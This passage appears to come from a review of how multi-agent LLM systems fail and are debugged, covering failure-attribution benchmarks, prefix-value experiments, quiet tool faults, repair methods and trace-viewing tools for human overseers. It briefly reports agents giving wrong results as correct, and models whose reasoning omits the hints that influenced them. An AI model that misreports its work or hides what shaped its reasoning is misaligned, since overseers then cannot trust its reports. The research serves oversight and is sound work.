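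When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 38%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. When the user corrected a mistake, Opus succeeded on more than half of the tasks, while most models almost never succeeded without the correction, so the agents do use explicit messages. However, Zou and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the agents had the complete request from the start, so it is unclear how many of the failures were due to the interruption rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

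Among the common outcomes, the Claude models used the most extra tokens on tasks they failed both with and without the message, where Haiku averaged 2,624 extra output tokens. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. Zou and colleagues say the agent may acknowledge such a message, but in this run it left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. As in the shipping example, the agent had the new information but used a result based on the old starting point.

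Unlike a user's message, a subagent's report may give no sign that something has changed. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one subagent that reports passing tests and another that then cleans up the code. The test report no longer applies to the current code, but the main agent receives no message about this. The benchmark has 200 tasks in which subagent results arrive while the main agent is working. Half of the score depends on whether the agent responds by making the necessary changes, keeping valid work, avoiding harmful changes and repeating the right checks. The other half depends on the final state of the work.

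Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100. The benchmark is solvable, since reference programs written for each event scored at least 96.4. For three of the agents, Zeng, Ou and colleagues also replayed what the same model would have done without seeing the new result, and these continuations scored between 3.7 and 16.1. The agents therefore reacted to new results, but often incorrectly. Their average scores for four of the eight kinds of event were:

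| Event | Average score |
|---|---|
| An outdated result arrives after a newer one | 40.2 |
| An authoritative result arrives late | 29.1 |
| A subagent fails | 12.2 |
| A report arrives twice | 8.6 |

The two lowest scores are for events in which the agent should leave most of its work unchanged. These scores count runs that ended before the result arrived as zeros, so they may exaggerate how often agents damaged valid work.

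The agents completed 26.0% of the tasks when results arrived one at a time and 29.7% when the harness held all results until every subagent had finished. Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens when results arrived one at a time. Waiting can therefore save tokens and raise the completion rate, but it prevents agents from acting early on a result that overturns the plan.

Zeng, Ou and colleagues told three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result. The agents' scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and they made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers did not report whether the agents followed the instruction. If the agents did, their main difficulty was working out what a result affected, and recorded dependencies could help with that.

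### Cancelling subagents

A change of plan can leave several subagents working on obsolete tasks. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026), a manager keeps a graph of subtasks and can add, rewrite or cancel them as results arrive. When asked to count the extra-legroom seats on a Ryanair flight, the manager retried the search until an attempt succeeded and abandoned two fallback attempts.

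Koh and colleagues tested their system on 36 desktop tasks. It succeeded on 27.8% of them when the manager could not change its first graph and 58.3% when it could make up to ten changes. They did not test cancellation separately, and the graphs grew on average, so much of the benefit probably came from added attempts. The manager changed its graph in 46% to 75% of tasks across benchmarks, but those figures include retries and extra searches, so they do not measure how often a finding overturned the plan.

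An orchestrator can also cancel work too early. The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) stops the remaining workers once it decides a subtask is finished, which saves computation only if that decision is right. Zeng, Ou and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held a required set of plans. The harness shut down the subagent before it could deliver them, and the task failed. A record of which results the answer needed would have let the harness block the shutdown.

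Pausing a subagent is less drastic. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can stop, keep its history and return control to the orchestrator, which either changes the subagent's instructions and lets it resume or terminates it. In the cycling run, the code agent could pause, receive the new start year and continue with the table it already has.

### Plans that were wrong from the start

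Version checks need a known change and an accurate record of what depends on it. For example, agents that kept trying to install software without internet access had received no notice that their plan was impossible. When the record is incomplete, Chowdhury suggests treating a result with unknown dependencies as if it depended on everything. This avoids reusing outdated results but also discards valid ones.

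Even a perfect record cannot reveal a bad decision that was based on current information. In a control test by Chen and colleagues, two of the 30 decisions were wrong even though the inputs did not change and the version checks found no violations. Likewise, every version number in the original cycling run would match, yet the orchestrator could still publish the wrong city.

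## Finding the step that caused a failure

The wrong city first comes out ahead in span 12 of the cycling run, when the code agent's script computes the growth rates. The script is correct, so a developer who starts there will find nothing to fix. The search agent made the mistake in span 8, when it left the footnote out of its summary. Errors often become visible only after later steps have used the faulty output, and by then several steps look wrong because their input was bad.

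*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes five stages of an error: its origin, its activation, the first visible deviation, the downstream symptoms and the final failure. In the cycling run, the error originates in the summary in span 8. It becomes active when the code agent writes a script that treats the counts as comparable, and it becomes visible when one city comes out far ahead. The report of the growth rates is a downstream symptom, and the orchestrator's answer is the final failure.

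A failure can surface long after the step that caused it. *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes an agent that had to recover records from a database. Six of the records existed only in a log file beside the database, and one of the agent's first commands deleted that file as a side effect of reading the database. No command returned an error. The agent tried to back up the log too late, and later deleted a rebuilt copy with the same kind of read. It worked out what was happening only near the end of 97 tool calls, and then ran out of time. Repeating the last step would not have recovered the records.

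### Two definitions of the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the decisive step counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) instead uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. It also takes the agents' roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and another is meant to check facts, the run can still recover until the checker misses the error, so the paper attributes the failure to the checker's step.

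Suppose that the orchestrator's instructions in the cycling run include checking that figures are comparable, and that it would have handled the footnote correctly if it had seen it:

| Step | What happened | Would correcting it have saved the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span 8 | Search agent leaves out the footnote | Yes | Yes, the orchestrator can still check the source |
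| Span 9 | Orchestrator delegates the calculation without checking | Yes | Yes, it can still check before answering |
| Span 11 | Code agent writes the script | No, the script is correct | Yes |
| Span 14 | Orchestrator answers without checking | Yes | No |

Under the counterfactual definition, the decisive step is span 8 and the search agent is responsible, whereas under the other definition the decisive step is span 14 and the orchestrator is responsible. The first diagnosis would lead a developer to rewrite the instructions for summaries, and the second would lead them to strengthen the final check.

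Both definitions still require judgement. A better plan in span 2 would also have prevented the failure, so applying the counterfactual definition means deciding whether the original plan was an error or merely not ideal. Taken literally, the inevitability definition would place most decisive steps late in the run, because a model can in principle detect its mistake at any time. Chen and colleagues' annotators evidently do not take it that literally, since most of their labels for two of the three systems fall early in the run.

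Comparisons between studies therefore need care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labels the origin of each failure, and warns that its labels may not match the decisive steps other annotators chose for the same runs.

### Kinds of failure

A developer who knows which step caused a failure still needs to know what kind of mistake to look for. MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes 14 failure modes in system design, coordination between agents, and verification of the result. In the cycling run, the missing footnote would be a coordination failure and the missing check a verification failure. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the taxonomy summarises more than 1,600 traces and shows that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. Switching to a stronger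 model may therefore not be enough to fix a badly organised team of agents.

In Chen and colleagues' data, agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on outside systems caused at least about half of the failures. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29%, depending on the system.

### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, produced 58 of the runs, and teams assembled by a program produced the other 126. The tasks come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, which tests web research. Experts read the logs in several rounds and agreed on a responsible agent and a decisive step for each failure. They did not rerun the agents, so the labels are judgements about what a correction would have achieved.

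The benchmark tests three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- **All-at-once.** The judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step.** The judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step is left.

All-at-once was the most accurate method for finding the agent (53.5%), and step-by-step was the most accurate for finding the step (14.2%). Finding the agent is easier partly because a run has fewer agents than steps, but the step-level results were still very poor. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists results for judges that do not know the task's correct answer. On the automatically assembled teams, the three methods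 found the right step in 16% to 18% of runs, while random guessing found it in 19%.

### Better evidence and better methods

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures from such logs. For example, if a search agent omits a footnote, a developer needs the agent's input to check whether the footnote was there.

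Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems, using a proxy to record every request, response and tool interaction. A judge that could search these full traces identified the agent that caused the failure in 65.9% of runs and the exact step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%, so the missing information matters most for finding the step. Storing only the agents' outputs saves space but makes later diagnosis much harder.

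The judge also had the correct answer to each task, which operators often lack. Without the answer, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy to 33.3% with the answer and 27.6% without it. Early errors were harder to find in Magentic-One, where the judge identified 8% of the earliest third of the decisive steps and 52% of the latest third. Bad plans and wrong assumptions often have no obvious effect until much later.

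Giving the judge more text does not always improve attribution, however. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that removing irrelevant execution details before attribution improved all six methods it tested. GPT-5 gained 13.6 percentage points in step accuracy. Besides each agent's input, the judge needs a way to select the relevant parts of a long trace.

EMFA, a system by Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and uses a language model to trace which earlier steps supplied its information. It then works forward, noting where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It looks for unproductive loops separately, because a loop doesn't always pass on wrong information. The two searches leave at most four candidate steps, and a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed. On Who&When, EMFA found the right step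 in 32.8% of the hand-built team's runs and 50.0% of the others. Without the search for loops, the second figure fell to 33.3%.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports higher scores with a similar approach. In one example, the task is to count the films that appear in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieves the correct table at step 12, a second agent overlooks the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and step 19 gives the count as five instead of six. DeFA links the three steps, compares the table with how the second agent used it, and correctly selects step 16.

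Both systems reconstruct dependencies that ordinary traces do not record, and a language model can get those dependencies wrong. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ASCon* with a small model trained to find faulty agents and steps. The model normally links each step only to the steps immediately before and after it. When they replaced these links with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its accuracy at finding the faulty step fell by about 6 percentage points on coding and mathematics tasks.

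The main results, in percent, are:

| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | Who&When | about 69 | about 45 |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, small model alone | Who&When | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, small model assisting DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Who&When | 67.4 | 43.5 |
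| Jiang and colleagues, small model alone | TracerTraj | 81.0 | 63.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | TraceElephant | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| All-at-once with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4 | 80.3 |

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. Deng and colleagues tried the plain all-at-once method with three recent models, and it found the right step in only 15% to 18% of Who&When runs. The large improvements came from methods that organise the trace first. The small model in *ASCon* did much worse on Who&When than on TracerTraj, which supplied its training data. But its suggestions raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy from 22.3% to 43.5%, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar systems.

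An answer that is a few steps off may be good enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. DeFA located 71.7% of the decisive steps to within three steps in either direction with GLM-5.2, and the plain all-at-once method located 68.5%. These percentages are less impressive because the runs of the automatically assembled teams average only about ten model calls, so a seven-step window can cover most of such a run.

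### Known errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its pipeline repeats the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserts an error. The benchmark keeps a run only if the inserted error turned success into failure, so the responsible agent and step are known (*ReCast*, 2026).

The same all-at-once method with the same model found the right step in 69.7% of these runs with inserted errors and 17.9% of the runs in Who&When. Part of the gap may come from mistaken or debatable labels in Who&When. Inserted errors are probably also easier to find because they stand out from the sound steps around them, while a natural failure often has several weak steps. Operators will probably see accuracy below 69.7% on their own traces.

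Long traces of natural failures can be even harder to diagnose. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a GPT-4o judge on 143 real traces of about 32 spans each. The judge came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of them and never named the exact step. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it received only each step's name, status and attributes, so these results underestimate what current judges can do.

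### Measuring where the chance of success fell

All these scores depend on labels, and most labels for natural failures come from people or models that read the run afterwards. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use an experiment instead of a reader's judgement. They restart the agent from intermediate points of its failed run and count how often it succeeds from each one.

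The prefix value *V*(*t*) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the state after step *t* with the rest of its budget. The loss at a step is

Δ(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*)

and dividing it by *V*(0), the agent's chance of success at the start, gives the step's share of the total loss. Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of its attempts, and one failed run goes like this:

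| After step | Chance of success | Loss at this step | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | | |
| 1 | 60% | 0 points | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 40 points | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | −5 points | −8% |
| 4 | 5% | 20 points | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 5 points | 8% |

Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss the decisive step, which here is step 2. Step 3 was a partial recovery. They also identify a point of no return, the step from which they can be statistically confident that the chance of success stays below 15%. In this example it would be step 4. This threshold is a measurable substitute for inevitable failure, which nobody can prove because that would require testing every possible continuation.

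To measure *V*, they rebuild the files and software as they were after a given step, give the agent its recorded history, and let it continue with a new random seed. They begin with eight continuations at regular intervals, then add more where the chance of success falls sharply. Analyzing one failed run takes 331 continuations on average.

The coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the agent was based on Qwen3.6-27B. The method needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves, because the chance of success on a task it never solves is zero from the start and cannot fall. Only 21 of 150 tasks met this condition, and about a quarter of the runs chosen for study could not be replayed exactly. That left 47 failed runs. A second, weaker agent based on Qwen3.5-9B supplied another 60.

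The decisive step came early for both agents, at a median of 28% of the way through the run for the first and 27% for the second. In 35 of the first agent's 47 runs, it came no later than the first edit to the code. The agent was usually only reading files at that step. In one run, it did a harmless file search at step 6 but drew the wrong conclusion about which part of the program to fix, and its success rate fell from 9 out of 32 continuations to none. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) labelled errors on SWE-Bench Pro and found a similar pattern, with 57.1% of the critical errors in the agent's reasoning and only 13.0% in its actions.

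A developer who waited for an error message would usually have acted too late. In 7 of the first agent's 47 failed runs, no test failed and no script crashed after the first edit. It is unclear whether a monitor could have recognised the trouble at the decisive step, because Shen and colleagues found these steps only by rerunning the agent hundreds of times.

### What the judges marked instead

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 runs. Of the 188 answers, 26 were "no mistake" and only 7 were the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those may have been real errors that the agent later repaired, but marking them does not help explain a failure.

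A human annotator with a software background did not clearly do better. The annotator marked a mistake in at most one of the ten successful runs. But when the researchers tested ten steps that the annotator had marked in failed runs, five showed no fall in the chance of success. One annotator and ten steps are too few for a firm comparison.

The judges scored low on exact steps partly because they were asked to name a single step, and many failures don't have one. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The finding that most marked steps did not lower the agent's chance of success is stronger evidence against the labels, because it does not depend on there being one correct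 step. For a gradual failure, a developer would learn more from the range of steps over which the chance of success fell than from a single step.

Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the curves would raise its expected success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the judges labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. But diagnosing one run this way takes 331 continuations, and the same computation could be used to attempt the task many more times. Prefix values are therefore mainly useful for testing diagnostic methods that need less computation. They also depend on the agent and its budget, so a step that ruins one agent's chances may do little harm to a stronger one.

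### Faults that arrive without an error message

A tool that returns something wrong can also cause a failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) inserted faults into the tools of six models in 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were loud, meaning that the agent received an error message. In the fourth, quiet kind, the tool reported success but returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

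| What the tool did | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Returned an error message | 91.3% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Worked correctly | 26.8% |

The last row shows how often agents reported a problem when the call had succeeded, as a baseline. A language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and the model's judgments matched a person's in 85.9% of the cases that both coded. An agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it would count as missing it.

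Agents detected each of the three loud faults 91% to 92% of the time, although the faults required different responses. Agents seem to react to the error message more than to the content of the result. Telling the agent to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models Kraishan tried it on. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovery did not differ significantly. The models were relatively old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so current agents may notice more faults.

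Quiet faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated environment. Agents reached the expected state in 60.4% of trials with quiet faults, compared with 63.3% of trials without faults. However, this measure doesn't cover what the agent told the user. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it, the trial counts as a recovery because the account is unchanged, even though the user was given the wrong balance.

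The trace of a quiet fault might not reveal the correct value, so a judge might attribute the failure to the agent that used the wrong value. Checking values when they enter the agent's context, for example against a permitted range or a second source, would catch some of these faults and leave a record of where they came from.

The model's reasoning, when a trace includes it, may leave out what led the agent to a wrong step. Kraishan cites earlier experiments in which models justified their answers without mentioning the hints that had influenced them. Reasoning models mentioned such hints only part of the time. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning gives the developer a good lead, but if none is mentioned, the developer still has to check the tool calls and their results.

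### From a diagnosis to a repair

A correct diagnosis is useful only if someone can act on it. In the database example, knowing which command deleted the log does not restore the six records. In other runs, the trace contains a failure that the agent has already repaired. Huang and Lim describe an agent whose certificate-checking script failed, so it rewrote the script and completed the task.

The LongH-Debug benchmark tests diagnosis and repair separately and then together. The completed experiments cover 200 failed runs for diagnosis, 120 for repair and 60 for the whole process. The target is 1,500 failed runs from seven environments, but the collection is not finished. Some planned analyses also have no measurements yet, including how results change as the distance between cause and effect grows.

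In the diagnosis experiment, a model that read the plain trace ranked the right event first in 42.0% of runs. Huang and Lim's system, TRACE, did so in 68.0%. TRACE lists the task requirements still unmet and the earlier events that affected them, so the model looks for the step that left a requirement unmet rather than one that looks wrong.

For the repair experiment, every method received the same independently verified fault, so none could fail because of a bad diagnosis:

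| Method | Tasks completed | Harmful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent simply continues | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| A fresh agent attempts the repair | 42.5% | 5.8% |
| Choose the most informative checks first | 50.0% | 4.2% |
| The same, but keep some budget for the repair | 61.7% | 3.3% |
| Plan up to two actions ahead | 67.5% | 2.5% |

Even the best method failed on about a third of the tasks. Reserving part of the budget for the repair raised the success rate by almost 12 percentage points, because otherwise further checks could use up the budget. In one run, eight checks and two repairs used up the budget before the system could confirm that either repair had worked. The method that planned ahead completed seven more tasks out of 120 than the simpler method with a reserve, but this difference may be due to chance.

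In the 60-task experiment, 31.7% of tasks succeeded with the basic versions of diagnosis and repair. Better diagnosis alone raised this to 43.3%, better repair alone to 45.0%, and both together to 66.7%. The combined gain was 10 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that better diagnosis helps more when repair is also better.

These tasks were unusually suitable for repair because each had a failed state that the researchers could restore, a prepared list of checks and repairs, and an independent test of the result. An operator whose agent has sent emails or changed a live database may have none of these.

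Developers can still use a diagnosis to improve later runs. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2% after existing multi-agent systems received feedback from its attribution model. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that turns past runs into reusable instructions, and accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with that system's usual method. DeFA identifies the exact step that caused the failure in only about half of the runs in Who&When, so an approximate diagnosis may be enough to write better instructions.

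## How people read traces and step into a running agent

Even the best automatic methods miss the exact step that caused the failure in about half of natural failures, so operators still have to read traces themselves. Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two failed GAIA runs of 71 and 90 messages, each more than 6,000 words long. Coding agents exchange far more text with their models, averaging between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens per run depending on the agent, according to a study that Hutter and Pradel cite. These records don't mark the step where the run went wrong. The five agent developers whom Epperson and colleagues interviewed saved each run as one long text file and read through it afterwards.

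### Five displays of the same trace

Developers have built several kinds of display to shorten this reading. Each one arranges the trace around a different question:

| Display | Question it answers | What it would show of the cycling run |
|---|---|---|
| Span tree | Which operation started which, and how long did each take? | The search agent took 17 of the 40 seconds, and every operation succeeded |
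| Conversation view | What text passed between the models, the tools and the agents? | The search result contains a footnote that is missing from the summary |
| Timeline | In what order did the agents search, calculate and check? | Two searches in a row, and no check before the answer |
| Dependency graph | Which earlier results did a step use? | The script used the search agent's summary, not the original table |
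| Token chart | Which steps used the most tokens, and on what? | Two equal peaks, from two copies of the same table |

Only the conversation view contains the footnote's text. The other displays help the operator decide which text to read. The dependency graph would be the most useful here if the trace recorded the necessary links, because the operator could follow it from the answer back to the summary and then to the search result.

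AgentStepper's conversation view has two columns, one for messages between the harness and the model and one for messages between the harness and the tools. Its one-sentence summaries focus on what is new since the previous message, and the developer can open the full text. This makes a long run much easier to skim, but the summary of the search result could easily leave out the footnote, as the search agent did.

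*Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) combines a timeline with a token chart. Each rectangle on the timeline is one model response with its tool calls. Below the full timeline, four copies each highlight one kind of step: looking for files, reading them, changing them, or running tests and other programs. The token chart uses the same horizontal positions as the timeline and separates text the model wrote from text the tools returned.

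Kawamoto and colleagues ran a coding agent ten times on each of two real bug reports. In two runs that attempted similar repairs, one agent tested its edits and the other did not. Two runs on the second bug both used many tokens, but for different reasons that a total token count would not show. One agent repeatedly reconsidered competing repairs, while the other read large files. An operator might tell the first agent to choose a repair, and the second to read only the relevant part of a file. Kawamoto and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations and have not yet tested whether the display helps other people.

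A graph can also show how one step influenced the next. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits each step of a code-repair run into the agent's thought, its action and the result, then connects these parts with links labelled, for example, "repetition", "misinterpretation" or "no influence". In the cycling run, a "repetition" link would connect the two searches, and a "no influence" link could connect the result containing the footnote with the agent's next thought.

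However, a person has to assign the labels, and in an earlier project it took months to label about 14,000 such links in 120 runs. To label the footnote as having no influence, a developer must already have noticed that the agent ignored it, so TraceView is more useful for studying and explaining failures than for finding them. Five researchers who tried it generally agreed that it made runs easier to scan than raw logs did, but one gave the lowest possible rating to the statement that the graph was interpretable without guessing. The survey did not measure whether they found more errors.

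### One failure in two displays

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how a user diagnosed a failure by moving between two displays. Their system, VibeTrace, draws the actions of the coding agent OpenCode as a graph and links each action to the corresponding text. The user had asked the agent to compare two ways of adding interactive elements to a chat application and present the comparison as a web page. The agent did the research but did not produce the page.

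The graph showed two branches, one for each subagent, with three failed actions in red on the second branch. The user opened the text for each one. The first was a web search that had hit a rate limit, but the following searches worked, so it had done no lasting harm. The second was a shell command that contained too much text, and the third was an invalid call to a file-writing tool. According to the agent's closing summary, the last two errors were connected. The subagent had no access to the writing tool, so it had tried to paste its entire notes into a single command. The user could fix the problem by granting that access.

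The graph narrowed a long run to three places worth reading, and the text showed which of them mattered. This works when a failed action leaves an error, but the graph would show no red actions for the cycling run because none of them left one.

Comparing two displays can reveal some silent failures. In one of Hutter and Pradel's examples, an agent proposed a code change and the tool reported success, but a fault in the harness kept the change from reaching the code. The conversation view shows only the success message, while AgentStepper's record of code changes shows no change at that point. This mismatch leads the developer to the fault.

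### Debuggers that can change a run

A developer who suspects a particular step can test the suspicion by changing it. AGDebugger does this for teams of agents that exchange messages:

1. Every message enters a queue. The user can let the queue run, pause it, or release one message at a time, and can send new messages to one agent or to all of them.
2. The tool saves every agent's state before each message. For a browsing agent, this includes the web address and the position on the page.
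3. When the user edits an earlier message, the tool restores the saved states from that point and starts a new branch of the conversation. The old branch stays on screen for comparison.
4. The edited message goes back into the queue, and the agents continue from there.

The restored state is approximate, because the tool can return a browser to an address but cannot restore everything on the website's servers. It also cannot unsend an email, so if the agent sent one after the restored point, the new branch may send it again.

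AgentStepper lets a developer pause an agent and edit the step in progress. To connect it to an existing agent, a developer inserts calls to the debugger wherever the harness queries the model or runs a tool. The three coding agents that Hutter and Pradel tried each needed five to seven such calls and about 40 changed lines of code. At a breakpoint, the harness sends the prompt, response, tool arguments or tool result to the debugger and waits. The developer can edit the text or leave it unchanged, and the harness continues with the returned version. In the cycling run, a developer could move the footnote to the top of the search result and see whether the summary then mentioned it.

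VibeTrace lets a user start a new branch from any earlier action. One user asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose the colours and visual style without asking. The user went back to the point just before the agent began building and told it to agree on the design with them first. The agent then asked about the design, and the user preferred the new result. The new branch kept the earlier discussion of features, so the user did not have to repeat it.

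These tools rerun everything after the change. *NormCode Canvas* (Guan, Li and Wang, 2026) avoids this with a dependency graph. When the user pauses at a step, replaces one of its values and resumes, the system marks every later result that depended on the old value as outdated and reruns only the steps that produced them. It can identify these steps because developers write the workflow in a planning language that restricts each step to the inputs it declares. An ordinary agent's model has no such restriction and could use any part of the history.

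Other tools are for people who supervise many agents over hours. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, give each agent a desk on a shared dashboard. The user can follow an agent's actions as they happen, see how it has divided its time, check the tokens used by each model call, or watch the commands it runs. There are three ways to intervene:

- A message from the user interrupts the agent and redirects it immediately.
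- A change to the task description takes effect once the agent has finished its current turn.
- The user can hand an unfinished task to a different model, for example if a small model has stalled.

AgentGUI can also have another model audit the work and send the agent back to it. In a test with four small models, one such audit raised completion rates by 6 to 34 percentage points, though the scoring program checked only whether the required files existed.

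### What the user studies measured

Most of these tools come with a small user study:

| Tool | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | 6 | The same tool without resets or an overview | Describe the errors in failed runs | Equally good descriptions, and 5 of 6 preferred the full tool |
| AGDebugger | 8 | None | Steer a failed run to the right answer in 30 minutes | 2 of 8 succeeded |
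| AgentStepper | 12, in two groups | Raw logs in a text editor | Answer 14 questions about a run | Score of 67%, against 64% with logs |
| AgentStepper | 11 of the same 12 | Raw logs in a text editor | Find a bug in each of two harnesses | 6 of 10 attempts succeeded, against 2 of 12 with logs |
| AgentGUI | 8, each using both displays | The dashboard of the Hermes harness | Answer 14 or 15 questions per run | 90 seconds per question and 93% correct, against 145 seconds and 80% |
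| VibeTrace | 20, each using both displays | OpenCode's own log | Answer 10 multiple-choice questions | 44 seconds per question and 95% correct, against 100 seconds and 76% |

AGDebugger's second study is the only one in the table that tested whether people could correct a run. The eight participants started with a list of errors found by six earlier participants, and they still succeeded only twice. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 65%. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool, so it could not measure how much AGDebugger helped.

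In 14 of their 24 edits, the participants made an instruction more specific. In the others, they simplified an instruction or changed the plan. One participant added an instruction in capital letters. Both successful participants edited an early message. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Late edits often had little visible effect, possibly because the model was still following the earlier messages in its context.

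The first six participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Resets therefore shorten the experiments that follow a diagnosis but do little to shorten the reading. Participants in the second study still rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, and several said changing a message helped them understand the agents.

AgentStepper's participants were computer science students and doctoral candidates, none of whom had built the agents. They worked with recorded runs, so the study tested the display but not the breakpoints or live edits. The display hardly changed their scores on general questions about a run, but it seemed to help them find bugs. For each of the two bugs, three of the five participants using AgentStepper found it, compared with one of the six using the logs. Hutter and Pradel report both differences as statistically significant, but for each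 bug, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AgentStepper's favour about one time in five. The two results together are more convincing than either alone. Participants also reported much less frustration with AgentStepper, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4 for the logs.

The evidence on speed is stronger. In the AgentGUI and VibeTrace studies, each participant used both the new display and the one it was compared with, which removes much of the variation between people. Participants were much faster with the new display in both studies. But they were answering questions about specific facts, errors or causes, written by the researchers who built the tools, and an operator with a failed run has no such questions to start from. AgentGUI's quiz also included directions on where to look in each display.

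People can check an agent's work faster without judging it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an agent's answer was correct. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

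An earlier study in the same paper, also with twelve people, compared three ways of summarising a run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the cycling run, because finding the counts, computing the rates and comparing the cities is a sensible plan.

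Judging by these studies, a structured display probably saves operators time when they know what they are looking for. It is unknown whether it helps them discover an unexpected fault in a run of several hours, because the sessions were short and most participants were seeing the agents' runs for the first time. Operators who know their own agents may make better corrections than these participants did. They may also read logs faster, which would reduce the advantage of a new display.

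### Whether trace feedback improved the agent

Yan and colleagues tested separately whether feedback on traces improves later runs. After a task, VibeTrace can turn a correction into a skill, a short written instruction for similar tasks. One language model judges whether the correction is likely to be useful again, and further model calls write and check the skill. The user who wanted to be asked about the meal application's design got such a skill, and the agent applied it to the next website.

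For the experiment, an agent built up skills on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then attempted 20 others five times each:

| Skills learned from | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% | 1.29 cents | 268 seconds |
| Traces | 65.0% | 1.20 cents | 257 seconds |
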